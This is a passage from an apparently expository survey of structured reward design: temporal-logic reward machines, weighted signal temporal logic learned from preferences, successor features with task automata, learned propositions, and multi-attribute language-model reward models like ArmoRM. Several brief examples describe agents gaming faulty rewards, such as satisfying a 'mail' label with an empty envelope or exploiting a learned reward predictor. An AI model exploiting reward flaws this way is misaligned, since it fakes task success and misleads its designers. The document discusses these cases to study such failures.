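This logic is so expressive that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Olivieri and colleagues therefore exclude conditions that compare a variable's present value with its next one. They replace each remaining condition with an ordinary proposition and build the automaton as before. The restricted logic can express tasks such as reaching one area and then another, but it can express a rule like "the speed must never rise by more than 5 in one step" only if the state includes the previous speed.

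Formulas of this kind rarely give any reward until the agent has learned most of the task, so Olivieri and colleagues combine two techniques. The first reuses each experience with every possible automaton state. A robot that delivers mail before coffee can also learn that the same delivery would have earned a reward after coffee. The second treats the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so that even a failed attempt provides an example of success.

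The experiments covered four car-parking tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. The combination of techniques was the best method or close to it on every task, and it was the only method that learned a successful policy on the hardest one. But the car received its exact position from the simulator. If it had to estimate its position from camera images, a readable condition on x and y would only be as reliable as those estimates.

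### What a person can check

Whether a run satisfies F(coffee ∧ X F mail) depends on the labelling function, the code that decides when "coffee" and "mail" are true. A person who knows the notation can work out which sequences of labels satisfy the formula, and a computer can list the automaton's states and test the formula on example runs, but neither check shows whether the labels are true at the right times. Olivieri and colleagues argue that treating the labelling function as a black box undermines the interpretability of the formulas. If the code for "mail" detects only that something has landed on the desk, the robot can satisfy that part of the formula by delivering an empty envelope.

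Errors also last longer than they do with step-by-step factors. If a detector wrongly reports coffee, an ordinary coffee factor gives one undeserved reward, but the automaton moves to "waiting for mail" and stays there, so the robot can earn the reward later without ever bringing coffee. With a 2% chance of a false report on each step, the chance of at least one within 50 steps is about 64%.

The designer usually chooses the weights. Brafman and colleagues mention learning them while keeping the formulas fixed, and later methods estimate them from people's preferences. In each case, a weight is hard to interpret without knowing how long its formula stays true, as in the example of the robot's shortcut past the ornament.

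Even readable formulas with correct labels don't give a unique decomposition. Suppose the robot receives 1 at each step if it has ever delivered coffee, and another 1 if it has ever delivered mail. It would receive the same rewards from the formulas "it has delivered at least one of them" and "it has delivered both", each with weight 1. Both versions are easy to understand, unlike earlier examples of equivalent factors, such as coffee minus mail, which were unnatural enough to reject on sight. One can't tell from the rewards which version the designer had in mind.

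## Temporal logic with weights learned from preferences

The formula "the ornament never breaks" is true whether a robot misses the ornament by a metre or by a centimetre. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, can express the difference between these runs. It keeps the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", usually with time limits, but its basic statements are inequalities about measurements, such as "the distance to the ornament is at least 0.5 metres".

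Each formula then has a robustness, a number that measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates it. For a basic inequality, this is the margin. If the inequality requires the robot to be at least 0.5 metres from the ornament, and its distances on three steps are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.9 metres, the margins are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness of "always at least 0.5 metres away" is 0.1. "Eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The run satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero does not determine which.

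### The minimum and the sum

Suppose a run scores −1 on keeping clear of the ornament and 5 on arriving in time. The negative score means the robot has violated a requirement, but a linear reward with equal weights of 1 adds the scores to get 4, which looks like a good run. Taking the minimum instead gives −1, so the violation is still visible.

In a weighted sum, a high value on one factor can offset a violation of another. A designer can try to prevent this by raising the weight on clearance, and any weight above 5 makes this particular sum negative. But if the robot comes too close by only 0.01, the weight must exceed 500, and no finite weight is enough for every violation. With the minimum, a surplus on one requirement cannot make up for a violation of another.

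The minimum ignores every score except the worst, so a run with scores of −1 and 5 rates no higher than one with −1 and 0.1. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, call this masking and give an alternative that avoids it. If all the scores are positive, the alternative takes their weighted geometric mean. Otherwise it adds up only the negative scores, each multiplied by its share of the total weight. With equal weights, scores of 1 and 4 give 2, and scores of −1 and 5 give −0.5. Positive scores therefore affect the result only when the run satisfies every requirement.

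### What a weight means

Weighted signal temporal logic attaches a positive weight to each part of an "and" or "or", and to each time step of an "always" or "eventually". In the simplest version, the robustness of "p and q" is

min(w_1 × robustness of p, w_2 × robustness of q).

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and the minimum or maximum of scores that share a sign keeps that sign. Applying this step by step from the basic inequalities up to the whole formula shows that its weighted robustness always has the same sign as its unweighted robustness, which is the soundness result. Weights can change the order among runs that satisfy the formula and among runs that violate it, but they can't move a run from one group to the other.

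An important requirement should have a large multiplier when the robot violates it and a small one when the robot satisfies it. The large multiplier makes the violation count as worse. The small one makes the satisfied requirement more likely to determine the minimum, so that the robot tries to increase that margin. Mehdipour and colleagues therefore multiply a violated part of an "and" by its share of the total weight, and a satisfied part by 1 minus that share. With weights of 4 for clearance and 2 for punctuality, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. If the robot satisfies both by 0.25, clearance scores 0.083 and punctuality 0.167. If it violates both by 0.25, they score −0.167 and −0.083, so clearance determines the minimum in both cases.

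The weights matter most when no run can satisfy every requirement. In one of Mehdipour and colleagues' examples, a car can reach its destination only by driving through a blocked area or leaving its lane. Giving more weight to avoiding the blocked area makes leaving the lane the better choice.

Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that this scaling lets a requirement with zero weight determine the result. With scores of 1, 3 and 3 and shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the scaled scores are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the minimum comes from the requirement with zero weight. They replace the minimum with a weighted average that leans towards low scores, and a parameter σ controls how strongly. This also lets a neural network learn the weights by gradient descent, and they use it to detect whether an office room is occupied. But averaging can let a high score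 offset a negative one, which taking the minimum prevented. With equal weights, scores of −1 and 5 average to about −0.99 when σ is 1, but to about 1.13 when σ is 10.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

People rarely know what weights to put in such a formula. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) infers them from choices between pairs of runs. Experts write the formula, and the algorithm looks for weights that give the preferred run in each pair the higher weighted robustness. If no weights fit every choice, it tries to fit as many as possible.

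Suppose run A has a margin of 0.2 for clearing the ornament and 0.6 for arriving on time, while run B has margins of 0.5 and 0.3. Without weights, B wins by 0.3 to 0.2. If the user prefers A, the weight on clearance must be more than 1.5 times the weight on punctuality, even though the user gave up some clearance to arrive earlier. This happens because Karagulle and colleagues multiply each margin by its weight, as above, so a larger weight on a satisfied requirement in an "and" makes it less likely to determine the score. A person who read the learned weights as a list of priorities would get this user's priorities backwards.

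Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same positive number does not change any ranking, and the researchers prove that searching weights between 0 and 1 is enough. The search is still hard because the number of correctly ordered pairs jumps as the weights change. The researchers tried two methods, neither of which is guaranteed to find the best weights. One draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. The other replaces the minimum, the maximum and the count of correct pairs with smooth versions and follows the gradient.

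Eight people took part in a pilot study with two simulated driving scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scenario, they chose one run from each of 50 pairs, and all the runs obeyed the traffic rules. The researchers repeatedly trained on 35 pairs and tested on the other 15. They compared their method with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both of these used six features of each run, five describing its frequency content and one giving its unweighted robustness.

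| Method | Stop sign, test accuracy | Pedestrian crossing, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted logic, gradient | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight people, these differences are too small to show that the minimum describes preferences better than a sum. All the methods did worse on people who answered less consistently when asked the same questions twice.

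The gap was much larger for safety. Using one participant's data, the researchers paired 100 runs that broke the stop-sign rule with runs that obeyed it. The Bradley-Terry model ranked the lawful run higher in only 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%, since their training data contained no violations. After training on 50 such pairs, they reached 87% and 100% on the remaining 50. The weighted formula scored 100% both times because a lawful run always has positive robustness and an unlawful one negative. For the same reason, the algorithm counts a preference for a rolling stop over a full one as a choice it can't fit.

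This guarantee needs some care with rules that demand an exact value. A full stop means a speed of exactly 0, which the logic expresses as "speed at least 0 and speed at most 0". The robustness of this condition can never exceed 0, so every lawful run would score 0 and no weights could rank one lawful run above another. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with a yes-or-no signal whose value is plus or minus infinity. The guarantee covers only the rules in the formula.

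### Searching for the best weights

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (November 2025), Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay found a way to solve the problem exactly. The problem is difficult because weights multiply each other when one operator contains another. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, which a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) can handle.

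Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method first removes the parts of the calculation that can't affect the result. Suppose the robot must visit room A or room B, and it visits only A. The score for B is negative, so it is never the maximum, whatever its weight. In general, if a run satisfies the formula, the algorithm can discard every part with a negative or zero score. If the run violates the formula, the algorithm keeps only the negative parts and uses their absolute values. The researchers prove that these steps leave the best weights unchanged.

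They first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. They built five pairs of trajectories and three sets of preferences between them. One set reversed a single answer from the original set, and another reversed every answer. Each set led to a visibly different route. This shows that the method responds to small changes in the answers, but the test involved no human participants.

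The second test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula combined five requirements, covering progress through the race, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The algorithm learned weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the researchers checked what share of driver pairs the formula ordered correctly in 2025. Without the cars that failed to start or finish, the new method scored 92.9% on the training races and 81.7% on the test race, while random sampling averaged 86.7% and 82.5%. With those cars included, the new method scored 85.3% on both, while random sampling averaged 81.2% and 78.8%.

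A closer fit to past races didn't reliably improve the ranking of a new one. When the researchers dropped lap times from the formula and included all the cars, even those that didn't finish, training accuracy was 90.2% but test accuracy was only 64.7%. The solver also had a four-hour limit, so even the training results may not be the best possible. Including the non-finishers moved starting position from first to third in the order of importance that Karagulle and colleagues read from the weights. Given how weights work in a minimum, teams should be cautious about using either order to plan a race.

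### Robustness as a training reward

Robustness can also serve as an agent's training reward. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, compared it with a weighted sum of distances to goals and obstacles. A well-tuned sum did about as well when a simulated arm had to reach one goal, but robustness did much better when the arm had to visit three goals in order. The researchers measured success by robustness itself, which favours the agent trained on it. A test on a physical robot gave clearer evidence. The robot trained on robustness put bread in a toaster in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-tuned sum never learned when to open its gripper.

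Li and colleagues warn that robustness depends on the scale of its parts. If the robot measures clearance in centimetres and lateness in hours, the two margins are hardly comparable, and one requirement can determine the minimum almost all the time. Choosing the units therefore has much the same effect as choosing weights, even though robustness doesn't require explicit weights. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's score by hand.

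In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues found that sums with fixed weights usually did better than Li and colleagues' reward. They sorted requirements into safety, reaching a target, and comfort, and tested one sum with equal weights and one with weights that decreased in that order. The table gives the percentage of 50 test episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached its target.

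| Task | Robustness | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 32 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
| Following a car | 12 | 73 | 81 | 99 |
| Lunar lander | 0 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker | 45 | 40 | 43 | 96 |
| Walker with obstacles | 0 | 3 | 3 | 85 |

The agent trained on robustness stayed safe in 92% of lunar-lander episodes but never landed on the pad. Berducci and colleagues suggest that one dominant requirement masked the others. They also conclude that sums are sensitive to the choice of weights, but the results of their two weightings never differed by more than 8 percentage points. Both weightings did badly on the walker, which suggests a problem with fixed weights in general or with other details of those rewards.

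Their own reward multiplies each requirement's score by the scores of all the more important requirements, then adds the results. If a car is safe (1), has driven half a lap (0.5) and scores 0.8 for comfort, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.9. If it hits a wall, the safety score is 0 and so is the total. Comfort therefore can't make up for a crash, although one comfort requirement can still make up for another. At each step, the agent receives the change in this total, plus a basic reward for reaching the target.

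A minimum also protects against violations only within a single run. Suppose one policy always achieves a robustness of 0.3, while another achieves 5 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth. The second policy averages 4.4, so an agent that maximises expected robustness will choose it and violate the formula in about one run in ten. Maximising the probability of satisfying the formula would instead favour the first policy.

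### Rewards during the run

Li and colleagues' agent receives its reward only at the end, because robustness depends on the whole run. The quantitative reward monitors in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) give a reward at every step. Each monitor is an automaton with registers that store quantities such as the lowest or highest score so far. Scores range from 0 to 1. For a cart that must balance a pole, the score for "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The register for "always balanced" stores the lowest score so far.

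The designer gives each formula a weight, as in the pairs of formulas and rewards described earlier. Once the agent violates a safety formula, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run, whatever else it achieves.

In 11 of 12 environments, agents with these monitors completed more of the task than agents with true-or-false monitors. The largest gain was on a swinging two-link arm, from 4.8% to 94.8%, while several other gains were below two percentage points. The environments' hand-written rewards still did better in nine of the 12. Adalat and Belardinelli attribute the differences between monitors to how well a designer can measure progress. For instance, in a grid with walls, the straight-line distance to the goal can lead an agent into a dead end. The completion measure may favour their method, since for the cart it averages the same two quantities that the monitor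 uses.

### What the minimum gives up

Successor features let an action's value be written as ψ·w because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which is not generally true when the sum is replaced by a minimum.

Suppose that under one policy, clearance and punctuality both score 1 in half the runs and both score 3 in the other half. Under another policy, one requirement scores 1 whenever the other scores 3. Each requirement averages 2 under both policies, so a weighted sum can't distinguish the policies. With equal weights, the minimum averages 2 under the first policy and 1 under the second. This average can't be calculated from the requirements' average scores, so successor features can't evaluate the policies. The robot could keep complete records of past runs and score them again when the user's weights change, but it could no longer compare actions by multiplying a few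 stored predictions by the new weights.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses robustness while keeping an outer sum. Several reward machines run in parallel, and a machine changes state when the robustness of a formula passes a threshold. Because the run is unfinished, the system calculates the range in which the final robustness must lie and compares one end of that range with the threshold. The total reward at each step is a weighted sum of the machines' rewards. If the agent's state includes all the history the machines need, its value again separates into ψ·w, with one factor for each machine. But a large reward from the delivery machine can offset a penalty from the one that protects the ornament.

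## Combining successor features with a task automaton

The rewards for true-or-false formulas add up, so they avoid the problem that a minimum causes for successor features. If the agent's state includes the formulas' automata, successor features can predict how often a policy will satisfy each formula.

### Formulas as factors

A set of formulas with rewards is already a weighted sum, with one true-or-false factor for each formula. Write u for the current states of all the automata taken together. Each factor then depends only on the robot's state s, the automaton states u and what happens next, so the earlier derivation works with the pair (s, u) in place of s:

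Q(s, u, a) = ψ(s, u, a)·w.

Entry i of ψ is the expected discounted number of steps on which formula i is true.

In the earlier choice between route A and the shortcut that breaks the ornament, with a single reward for completing the deliveries, the successor features for deliveries and breakages are (0.59, 0) on route A and (0.81, 0.9) on the shortcut. With weights of 1 and −2, the robot keeps to route A. If the user decides that the ornament hardly matters and changes its weight to −0.2, the shortcut has a value of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for route A, and the robot takes it without further learning.

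The drawback is that the robot must learn ψ for every combination of its own state and the automaton states. New weights take little extra computation, but new formulas require more learning because the predictions are specific to one set of formulas. If the user adds a rule with a two-state automaton, the number of combinations can double, and the robot has no prediction for the new factor. Its stored policies also ignore the new rule, because the robot was never rewarded for following it.

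### Ending each subtask at an exit

*Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) avoids this relearning by keeping the automaton out of the successor features. Its method uses exit states, where a proposition becomes true, such as the square in front of a coffee machine. The agent treats each trip to an exit state as a subtask that ends when it reaches any exit state.

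Each exit has its own factor, which is 1 on the step that ends there and 0 otherwise. A policy's successor features therefore give its chance of ending at each exit, discounted for travel time. The agent can learn these features once, in the ordinary state space, before anyone specifies a task. It uses optimistic linear support to build a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the exits.

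When the agent receives an automaton, it calculates a separate list of weights for each automaton state. The weight w_j(u) is the value of reaching exit j when the automaton is in state u. If reaching the exit completes the task, the weight is 1. Otherwise it is the value of carrying on from there:

w_j(u) = max over a and π of ψ^π(e_j, a)·w(u').

Here e_j is exit j, u' is the automaton state after the event at that exit, and the maximum is taken over every action a and every stored policy π. The agent starts with all the other weights at 0 and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. The weights always converge because every trip takes at least one step, so the discount shrinks any remaining error at each repetition.

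The agent then acts by generalized policy improvement, switching to a new list of weights whenever the automaton changes state.

### Two coffee machines

Suppose the robot has to collect coffee and then mail, and the office has two coffee machines. Machine 1 is 2 steps from the robot but 8 steps from the mailroom. Machine 2 is 4 steps from the robot and 3 from the mailroom. The mailroom is 6 steps from the robot, and the machines are 6 steps apart. With γ = 0.9, a trip of n steps multiplies the value of what follows by 0.9ⁿ. (Earlier examples left the first step undiscounted, but this scales every route's value equally.)

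Once the robot has coffee, reaching the mailroom completes the task, so the mailroom exit has a weight of 1. Before that, machine 1 has a weight of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, because a robot that gets coffee there is still 8 steps from the mailroom. Machine 2 is 3 steps from the mailroom, so its weight is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the robot visits the mailroom before it has coffee, it still has to walk 3 steps to machine 2 and 3 steps back, so the mailroom's weight is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

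| Automaton state | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Mailroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for coffee | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Waiting for mail | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1 |

At the start, going to machine 1 is worth 0.81 × 0.43, or about 0.35, and going to machine 2 is worth 0.66 × 0.73, or about 0.48, so the robot goes to machine 2. It finishes in 7 steps instead of 10. A robot with a single skill for getting coffee as quickly as possible would go to machine 1.

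If the user later wants only coffee, both machines have a weight of 1 and the robot goes to machine 1. It recalculates the weights but keeps the same policies and successor features.

### Why one policy per exit can be too few

In this example the robot needs only three policies, one for each exit, because its movements are predictable. Kuric and colleagues show that one policy per goal can be inadequate when movements are unpredictable. In a small environment called Double Slit, wind pushes the agent up or down by as much as three squares per step while it crosses towards two goals. Either goal completes the task, so the best plan is to keep to the middle and choose a goal late, after most of the wind's pushes, but an agent with one policy per goal has to commit at the start.

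Suppose a policy that aims for one goal has successor features of (0.6, 0), a policy that aims for the other has (0, 0.6), and a policy that stays flexible has (0.35, 0.35). When both goals have a weight of 1, the flexible policy is worth 0.7 and each of the others is worth 0.6. A convex coverage set includes the flexible policy because it is best for equal weights. In Kuric and colleagues' test, where each step gave a reward of −1, their agent averaged −19.7. The Logical Options Framework, a 2021 method by Brandon Araki and colleagues that learns one policy per goal, averaged −22.7.

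### The optimality theorem and the experiments

Kuric and colleagues prove that their method finds an optimal policy for any task automaton over the given propositions, even when movements are partly random. The proof relies on the guarantee for complete coverage sets and on the planning calculation converging to the weights that correctly value the rest of the task.

The theorem requires a complete set of policies with exact successor features. The agent must also know which proposition each exit makes true. Only exits may make propositions true, and no two propositions may be true at once. If the robot could deliver coffee and break the ornament on the same step, the designer would need a separate proposition for the combination. The only task reward is 1 for reaching a final automaton state.

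The experiments used two grids with three tasks each. Delivery had 225 states and four exits, and Office had 121 states and six exits: two coffee machines, two mail points and two offices. Every Office task ended at an office, but the agent first had to get coffee and then mail in one task, either coffee or mail in another, and both in any order in the third. Kuric and colleagues compared their method with the Logical Options Framework and with Q-learning on the combined states of grid and automaton, using five runs per task.

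Their agent was the first to reach optimal performance on both grids, and Q-learning was the slowest. In Delivery, the agent had only a small lead over the Logical Options Framework, and it did badly at first because it had too few policies to complete the tasks. In Office, the Logical Options Framework took a longer path than necessary when it had to collect coffee and mail in any order. It is guaranteed to be optimal only if each proposition has a single exit, and here each had two.

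Planning also took less computation. The complete sets contained 15 policies for Delivery and 12 for Office. For each automaton state in Office, one round of planning covers 72 combinations (6 exits and 12 policies), while the older method covers 726 (121 states and 6 policies). In Delivery, it covers 60 combinations, while the older method covers 900.

These grids are small and have few exits, and the set of policies can grow quickly as exits are added. Kuric and colleagues suggest either stopping before the set is complete and accepting a bounded loss in performance, or dividing a large environment into smaller ones.

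### What the exit weights mean

The weights in the table depend on the locations of the machines and the mailroom, so they don't describe anyone's preferences. Machine 2 has a higher weight than machine 1 because it is closer to the mailroom, although the user may not care where the coffee comes from. The mailroom has a weight of 0.53 before the robot has coffee, even though collecting the mail first does nothing for the task. Moving the mailroom next to machine 1 would change the weights without changing what the user wants.

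In this method, a person expresses what they want through the automaton, which treats every completed run as a success, with discounting to favour faster ones. That makes trade-offs awkward to express. In Delivery, Kuric and colleagues keep the agent away from obstacles by setting every factor to −1,000 when it hits one. The penalty is therefore 1,000 times the sum of the current weights, which for the weights in the table is about 1,690 before the robot has coffee and 2,160 afterwards. This works for something the robot must never touch, but not for an ornament that the user would give up for three coffees. A designer could presumably define several final states with different rewards, since the planning calculation doesn't depend on the final reward being 1, but the experiments don't test this.

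The successor features are easier to interpret than the weights because each entry refers to a known place. But each entry combines the probability of reaching that place with the time it takes to get there. An entry of 0.53 could mean that the robot is certain to arrive in 6 steps, or that it has a 59% chance of arriving in one step and otherwise never arrives.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) keep these quantities separate in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*. For each policy, they record the probability of reaching the goal at each place and time, and the probability of failing. They argue that maximising reward destroys this kind of interpretability and that values tied to a fixed reward stop being valid when the task or the world changes. The second criticism applies less to successor features, which don't include the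 weights. Their method first maximises the probability of reaching the goal without violating a constraint, then minimises the time taken. A user can't use this ordering to express that a broken ornament is exactly as bad as two missed coffees.

### Combining skills with logic instead of weights

Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, also teach an agent reusable skills before it receives an automaton, but they combine the skills with "and", "or" and "not". The agent learns a skill for each proposition, and each skill stores a separate value for every combination of propositions that could be true when the agent stops.

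Suppose the robot can stop with coffee only, with mail only or with both, and each outcome takes equally long to reach. The coffee skill might have values of (0.8, 0, 0.8) for these outcomes, and the mail skill (0, 0.8, 0.8). Taking the larger value for each outcome gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the values for "coffee or mail". Taking the smaller gives (0, 0, 0.8), the values for "coffee and mail", which is the both-or-nothing preference that the weighted sum couldn't represent. For "not", the agent adds the highest and lowest possible values and subtracts the skill's values. The problem with taking the minimum of averages doesn't arise here because the agent takes the minimum separately for each outcome.

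To follow a formula, the agent first plans over the automaton alone to find which event it should bring about next and which events would make the task impossible. It then builds a skill that brings about the desired event while avoiding the harmful ones. Skills can also record whether a proposition has changed along the way, so the agent can, for example, reach a coffee machine without breaking a decoration.

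Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy always completes the task if movements are deterministic and the agent can bring about every event in the automaton from any state. The policy may not take the shortest route, because the automaton contains no distances. With two coffee machines, for example, the robot would go to machine 1 and take 10 steps. The agent can then improve the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

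The researchers tested the method on four tasks in an office grid. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. The agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps and reused them for every task. Without further learning, it performed close to optimally, while Q-learning failed completely on the hardest task even with 400,000 steps. Further learning improved the agent's results where they weren't already optimal.

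In both this method and Kuric and colleagues', a programmer supplies the labelling function, so the guarantees are only as good as its labels.

### Following unseen formulas with one network

A neural network can also learn to read the formula. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, train a single policy on many formulas so that it can follow new ones without more training. For each new formula, their system builds an automaton and searches it for ways to satisfy the task. It then turns each way into a sequence of steps, where each step has one logical condition the agent should make true and another it must avoid.

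The system makes each transition condition as short as possible. Suppose the automaton moves forward when a occurs alone, with b, with d, or with both. If c is the only other event, the system replaces these four combinations with "a and not c". An agent that has learned about a and c separately can then apply that knowledge to a combination it has never seen.

The network takes later steps into account when it chooses how to complete the current one. Jackermeier and colleagues give the example of a room that locks when the agent enters. If the agent can achieve its first goal either in that room or elsewhere, and its second goal is outside the room, it should achieve the first goal elsewhere. The two coffee machines pose a similar problem. The agent has to learn this foresight from training, whereas Kuric and colleagues' planner calculates it and comes with a guarantee. Jackermeier and colleagues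 report that their method outperforms earlier ones across a wide range of tasks. It also assumes that the labelling function and the possible combinations of propositions are known.

### Learning propositions from labelled examples

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the programmer's labelling function with one learned from a small set of recorded runs, in which each state is labelled with the propositions that are true in it. The agent uses the learned function to track its progress through a reward machine and to calculate its own rewards. It therefore needs no further labels for a new task, although it still has to practise the task.

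The recorded runs also provide two value functions for each proposition, one for making it true and one for making it false. The agent combines these, taking the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and", to estimate how close it is to completing each step. These estimates can be wrong. An agent next to a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so taking the minimum makes a red triangle seem close even if the only one is far away. Li and colleagues therefore use the estimates only for bonuses that speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

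They tested the method on a grid seen through images and on a simulated robot arm with three boxes and two drawers. The arm never handled more than one box in any recorded run, but the agent learned to pick up all three in order. When it had to hold up the red box for as long as possible, it scored 1,538, compared with 736 for the best recorded run. It succeeded in about 61% of attempts at a task that involved finding and lifting the green box. All the comparison methods, including versions of the new method with simpler bonuses or none, scored 0 on all three tasks.

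One comparison method predicted the reward for each whole task directly. On the robot arm, its policy scored highly by its own predictions but close to 0 by the true labels, which shows the risk of learned rewards. Learning individual propositions worked better in these tests, but an agent with a faulty proposition could fail in the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity in the propositions remains a concern. A hand-written function supplied the labels in their experiments, so the tests show that an agent can generalise from a few correct labels, but not how it would cope with human labellers' mistakes and disagreements.

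### Learning propositions from rewards

Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) use no labels in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Their agent knows the formula for each training task and receives 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. It has to learn what the propositions mean from these rewards and its camera images.

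A neural network assigns each image a probability for every proposition, and a version of the automaton that works with probabilities turns these into a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network to bring the predictions closer to the actual rewards. If the formula is "coffee, and afterwards mail" and the reward arrives on the sixth step, the sixth image probably shows mail and an earlier one coffee.

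A single formula may not determine which label belongs to which item. If the task is to collect coffee and mail in either order, a network that swaps the two labels still predicts every reward correctly. Pannacci and colleagues call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. Adding "coffee, and afterwards mail" to the training tasks rules out the swap, because a network with swapped labels would predict rewards for the wrong order. The researchers trained on 10,000 formulas and found that this variety gave the network enough information.

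The table compares their agent with one that received the true labels and with a 2020 method by Yen-Ling Kuo and colleagues that also learns without labels. The scores are average total rewards, so 1 means success in every attempt. The first environment is a grid resembling Minecraft, and the second is a flat surface with coloured zones. The agents never trained on the "harder" tasks, which have longer sequences on the grid and more parallel sequences on the surface.

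| Tasks | Learned propositions | True labels | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, harder sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Surface, sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Surface, harder sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| Surface, sequences with something to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

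On most tasks, the agent performed nearly as well with learned propositions as with true labels. In the last row, every method failed, including the one with true labels. The learned labels were still more than 95% accurate there, so the difficulty was finding a good policy.

Every proposition in these tests described where the agent was, such as on a particular object or in a particular zone, and exactly one was true at a time. "The ornament is broken" would be harder to learn from images, because it can remain true wherever the robot goes.

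The rewards also depended on the true labels, because the simulator used them to decide when the agent had satisfied a formula. In a real office, a worker could instead tell the robot when it has completed or failed a task. That is less work than labelling every event, but the worker's mistakes would affect what the robot learns to label as coffee or mail.

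## Named attributes and rubrics in language-model rewards

The factors in a language model's reward are usually judgements about an answer, such as how helpful, correct or safe it is. A reward model can learn to predict these judgements from rated examples. Alternatively, someone can write a rubric that lists criteria and their weights, and have a language model check which criteria the answer meets. Both methods give a weighted sum of named factors, but the names and weights can mislead a reader about why one answer scored higher than another.

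### ArmoRM and its gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an early reward model of this kind, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They noticed that some comparison datasets had started out as ratings. Converting ratings to comparisons loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same afterwards as a pair rated 2 and 3, so they trained on the ratings themselves.

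Wang, Xiong and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3 8B, Meta's language model, that several of them had helped turn into a Bradley-Terry reward model in earlier work. This network converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers. They left the network unchanged and used linear regression on those numbers to predict ratings of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from eight datasets.

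The next step was to combine the 19 scores. Fixed weights seemed too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, but hardly at all when someone wants help with a maths problem. A second, smaller network, called the gate, therefore produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Its only input is the prompt, so all answers to the same prompt get the same weights.

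Nobody labels the correct weights for a prompt, so the gate learns them from ten datasets of comparisons. For each pair of answers, training puts the difference between their weighted scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the gate to make the recorded choice more probable. The weights must add up to 1, so the gate can't widen this difference by raising them all. Instead, the difference is scaled by a learned multiplier, which starts at 100. At that value, a difference of 0.02 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance of being chosen.

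ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. A reward model with more than 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. The gains over the Bradley-Terry model were largest on difficult chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. This comparison can't show how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM also had the attribute ratings and a correction for verbosity.

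Other models soon overtook it, including the best HelpSteer2-Preference model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench the same year. Researchers have since developed the design in two directions. Sparse mixture-of-experts reward models keep the gate but learn their factors from ordinary comparisons, so they need no attribute ratings and their factors have no names in advance. Rubrics still have named factors, but they use criteria written for each prompt instead of a fixed list of attributes.

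### Attributes that favour long answers

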